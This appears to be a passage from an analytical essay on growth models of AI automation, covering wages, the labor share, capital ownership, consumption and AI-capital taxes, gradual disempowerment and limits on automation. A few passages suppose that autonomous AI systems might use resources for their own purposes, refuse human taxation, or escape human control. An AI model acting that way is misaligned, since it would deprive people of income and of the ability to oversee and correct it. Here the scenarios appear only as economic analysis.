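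The drop of 11.5 percent in cognitive wages depends heavily on how quickly employers cut pay. If wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, with hardly any extra unemployment. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 percent higher, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model leaves out the fall in consumer spending that would normally follow when many people lose their incomes. That fall could make all of these outcomes worse.

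Faster research drives the most explosive growth models, but it adds very little in these scenarios. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. AI raises research spending only in proportion to GDP, and physical tasks still slow research because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics. New ideas also take decades to have their full effect. Most importantly, research in the model doesn't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues assume the pace of AI progress, which rules out the feedback behind Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity. They consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

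## What the models imply for human income and human control

Wages could collapse without making people poor, since people could also receive income from property or from the state. But they could lose influence as well as income if their influence depends on their work. The growth models include no politics and no AI that owns property, so conclusions about who gets the income and who controls the economy require assumptions from outside the models.

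### Where the labor share and wages end up

Once machines are good substitutes for people throughout production, labor's share of income falls toward zero in every case that Trammell and Korinek consider. Because the number of machines grows relative to the number of people, almost all of the extra output goes to whoever owns the machines.

The exception is an economy in which machines can build more machines by themselves but only partly replace people in making consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution in consumer goods is exactly one, workers keep a constant share of the income from those goods. If that share is two-thirds and the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption and wages both grow by about 9 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on that exact elasticity. If the elasticity is higher, the labor share falls, and if it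 is lower, consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive.

Wages depend mainly on how closely machines resemble people. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, although wages may fall in the occupations where the immigrants are strongest.

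| Assumption | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are imperfect substitutes for people | Falls toward zero | Rise ever faster |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | Falls toward zero | Stagnate |
| Machines build machines, but consumer goods still need people | Stays above zero | Rise ever faster |
| Imperfect substitutes, with a fixed factor | Falls toward zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with a fixed factor | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |

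The table is based on the assumption that inventors improve machines instead of making people more productive, because improving machines pays better once they are plentiful. Wages vanish in the last row because scarce land or minerals limit what an extra machine can earn, while each of these improvements leaves a person able to do a smaller fraction of a machine's work.

Better robots can also hurt workers by drawing equipment away from them. If some factories run on robots alone and others combine workers with equipment, owners respond to better robots by moving capital out of the factories that employ people. If equipment earns a third of the income in the factories that employ people, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'.

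A falling labor share may even have raised wages in the past. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output. The estimate looks fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the effect's sign.

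Horses are used as an example on both sides of the argument about wages. Trammell and Korinek observe that total spending on horses has fluctuated but not approached zero since motor vehicles replaced them. Korinek, writing alone, uses horses as a warning, because the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value even though they still have a comparative advantage at some things. Both claims can be true, since far fewer horses work today than in 1900.

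### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a more definite end point for wages. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work and shows that computers eventually take part in all of it. Other work, such as live entertainment, may stay entirely human.

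From then on, workers in bottleneck jobs earn what it would cost to replace them with computing power. If doing a technician's work takes computing power that rents for $50 an hour, the technician earns $50 an hour. People in jobs that are not automated earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, since otherwise employers would automate them. Wages therefore stop growing, while output keeps growing with computing power.

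The labor share then depends on how the computing power of human brains compares with that of the world's computers. The top of the range Restrepo uses for one brain is 10¹⁸ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁸ for eight billion people. Restrepo estimates that all of today's computers together perform about 10²¹. If computers reached 10³⁰, labor could earn at most about 1 percent of income.

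Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He proves this by imagining that some workers leave to set up a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most value, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios because the starting points differ. Restrepo's workers start without any computing power, so they can leave without losing anything. Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each, and full automation raises the annual return on a unit from 0.16 to 0.50. To recreate the old economy, each worker would have to rent 4.6 units for 2.30 but would produce only 2.14, so the zone would go bankrupt.

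Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper. Comparing full automation with no automation doesn't show whether workers would be better off than they are now, because today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Thompson and colleagues also question whether output can keep up with computing power if production needs scarce materials such as rare earths. Restrepo concedes that scarce resources weaken the proof, but argues that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help only the people who own some of those resources.

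### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh model an economy with a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. With the capital stock fixed, full automation cuts this household's wage from 1.40 to 0.50 but raises its total income from 2.14 to 2.80. If households owned different amounts of capital, a household with none would lose almost two-thirds of its income, and any household with less than about 58 percent of the average holding would be worse off.

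Fast growth would also magnify the effect of differences in saving on wealth. Suppose two families have equal wealth and no wages, and one reinvests half of its income while the other reinvests a fifth. If capital earns 11 percent a year, the thriftier family is five times as rich as the other after 50 years. If capital earns 30 percent, it is 59 times as rich, although the other family's wealth has grown eighteenfold. Trammell and Korinek think AI may eventually vindicate Piketty's concerns about the concentration of capital. They also cite evidence that people who live mostly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital.

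Taxes could offset this, but modern governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose taxing consumption instead, as long as people remain the main consumers. A consumption tax reaches people whatever the source of their income, and it doesn't discourage saving if the rate stays constant. The government would return the revenue to everyone in equal payments. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest preparing early, for example by creating public funds that buy shares in AI companies and spread the returns.

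A consumption tax would raise too little if autonomous AI systems used most resources for their own purposes. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, since whatever people take now can no longer grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4 percent. If machines produced 30 percent of their own value each year, as in the example economy, people would receive about 13 percent of output. If the AI systems reinvested everything else, that income would grow by 26 percent a year.

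Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about finding something to tax. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and most countries tax capital. He thinks capital taxes help people see an economic system as legitimate, and that this may matter more than the investment they discourage. Supporting displaced workers seems harder to him. He doubts that a large basic income would be enough and would rather subsidize work, including meaningful work that pays little today.

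His most serious objection concerns the tax on autonomous AI. If people no longer control the AI systems, it is unclear why those systems would let people tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's 4 percent is the best rate for a government that can still collect the tax.

Redistribution between countries is even harder. Korinek points out that no established global institution could do it on a large scale, and automation may devalue the labor-intensive industries that many developing countries rely on.

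### Whether people would lose their leverage

Weinzierl's question is part of a broader worry, often called gradual disempowerment, that people will lose influence once nobody needs them. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Machines can do all the work.
2. The economy no longer needs people as savers or customers either.
3. Governments and companies serve people's interests largely because they need them.
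4. Law, votes and ownership will not protect people once that need is gone.

Restrepo assumes full automation and states the consequence for work in his paper's title, "We Won't Be Missed". He argues that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI their work would not be missed.

But people would keep this leverage for longer than they kept their high wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn no more than machines once 82 percent of tasks are automated. A general strike at that point would still stop production, because only people can do the other 18 percent. The strike's power depends on what all workers add together, whereas the wage depends on what one more worker adds. After full automation, the same strike would reduce output by 18 percent, and by less every year as capital grew. Before full automation, people would control some of the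 weak links, and Charles Jones (2026) remarks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, when discussing the misuse of AI, that damaging a single link can be very costly.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine people's role as savers. They define breakaway as the point where savings from machine income are enough to pay for further automation. In their example economy, machine income is 30 in the first year and investment is 50, so workers' savings are essential. By year 10, machine income is 335 and investment is 202, so owners who save 61 percent of that income can fund all the investment themselves. Edhan and Hellman find that breakaway does not determine what happens to wages, so workers could still earn well after their savings are no longer needed.

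To replace people as customers, AI systems would have to direct spending, which ordinary growth models don't include. Korinek expects demand to shift from human consumption toward AI-driven investment in things such as energy and computing equipment, an idea he traces to a paper he wrote in 2019. Company officers must currently be human, but he thinks a growing number of jurisdictions may allow AI systems to fill the role.

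People would then compete with machines for scarce resources, and the owners of those resources could eventually receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek credit this point to Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek adds that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages. People who own neither land nor machines could then afford less of these necessities even as total output grows rapidly.

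Growth models cannot support the premise about why governments serve people, because it is a claim about politics. The best evidence comes from countries that depend on natural resources. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares, large differences in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in the state's source of revenue.

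Retired people are another reason to doubt that influence requires economic usefulness. They do little paid work, yet in rich democracies they vote, own property and receive pensions. The comparison is imperfect because workers, who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, have reasons to protect pensions.

Law and votes may also weaken as wealth concentrates. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not even be paid what their work adds to output. Korinek fears that change could come faster than political institutions can adapt.

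The argument gives good reason to think people would lose one important source of influence, but weaker reason to think they would lose all of it. It applies most clearly to people without property. As long as human owners direct the machines, some people remain in control, even if most don't. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if AI systems acted on their own goals and nobody could overrule them, which full automation alone doesn't imply.

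### Holding automation back

Societies could also try to keep labor scarce by reserving some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh consider such "nostalgic jobs", including those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, the minimum share of tasks that people must keep for labor to stay scarce falls as capital grows. It is 18 percent with 4.6 units of capital per worker and about 2 percent with ten times as much capital.

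Jobs that the law reserves for people may not stay human. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend leaving verdicts to people. Jobs that customers want a person to do, such as playing professional soccer, need no legal protection and are probably safer. Korinek expects some of this demand to shrink too, because people who insist on a human therapist, for example, would have to give up more and more quality as AI improves.

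Korinek and Suh also calculate how fast a government should let automation proceed if it wants to maximize wage growth. In their 20-year AGI scenario, it should allow 9 percent of the remaining human tasks to be automated each year. Technology lags behind that path until year 14, so the limit has no effect before then. Afterwards, the government holds automation back, and wages grow by 18 percent a year in the long run instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced without the limit.

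Slowing automation is hard to justify as a way of raising incomes. Once the slowdown reduces output to less than 5 percent of what a fully automated economy would produce, handing out 5 percent of the automated economy's output would give people more than everything the slowed economy produces. One advantage of the slowdown over such payments is that people remain necessary and don't have to rely on the goodwill of whoever makes the payments.

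A slowdown probably could not last under competition. Korinek and Suh's model has one government and no rival economies. A country that held back alone would fall further and further behind countries that didn't, and might eventually be unable to defend its choice. Employers inside the country would also have a growing incentive to break the rules or move abroad. After 20 years of 18 percent growth, wages would be 27 times as high, while a machine able to do the same work would still cost no more than 0.50 a year in the model's units. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about steering technology in workers' favor. Rising wages make it profitable to build machines that were once too expensive, so such a policy becomes harder to maintain as it raises wages.
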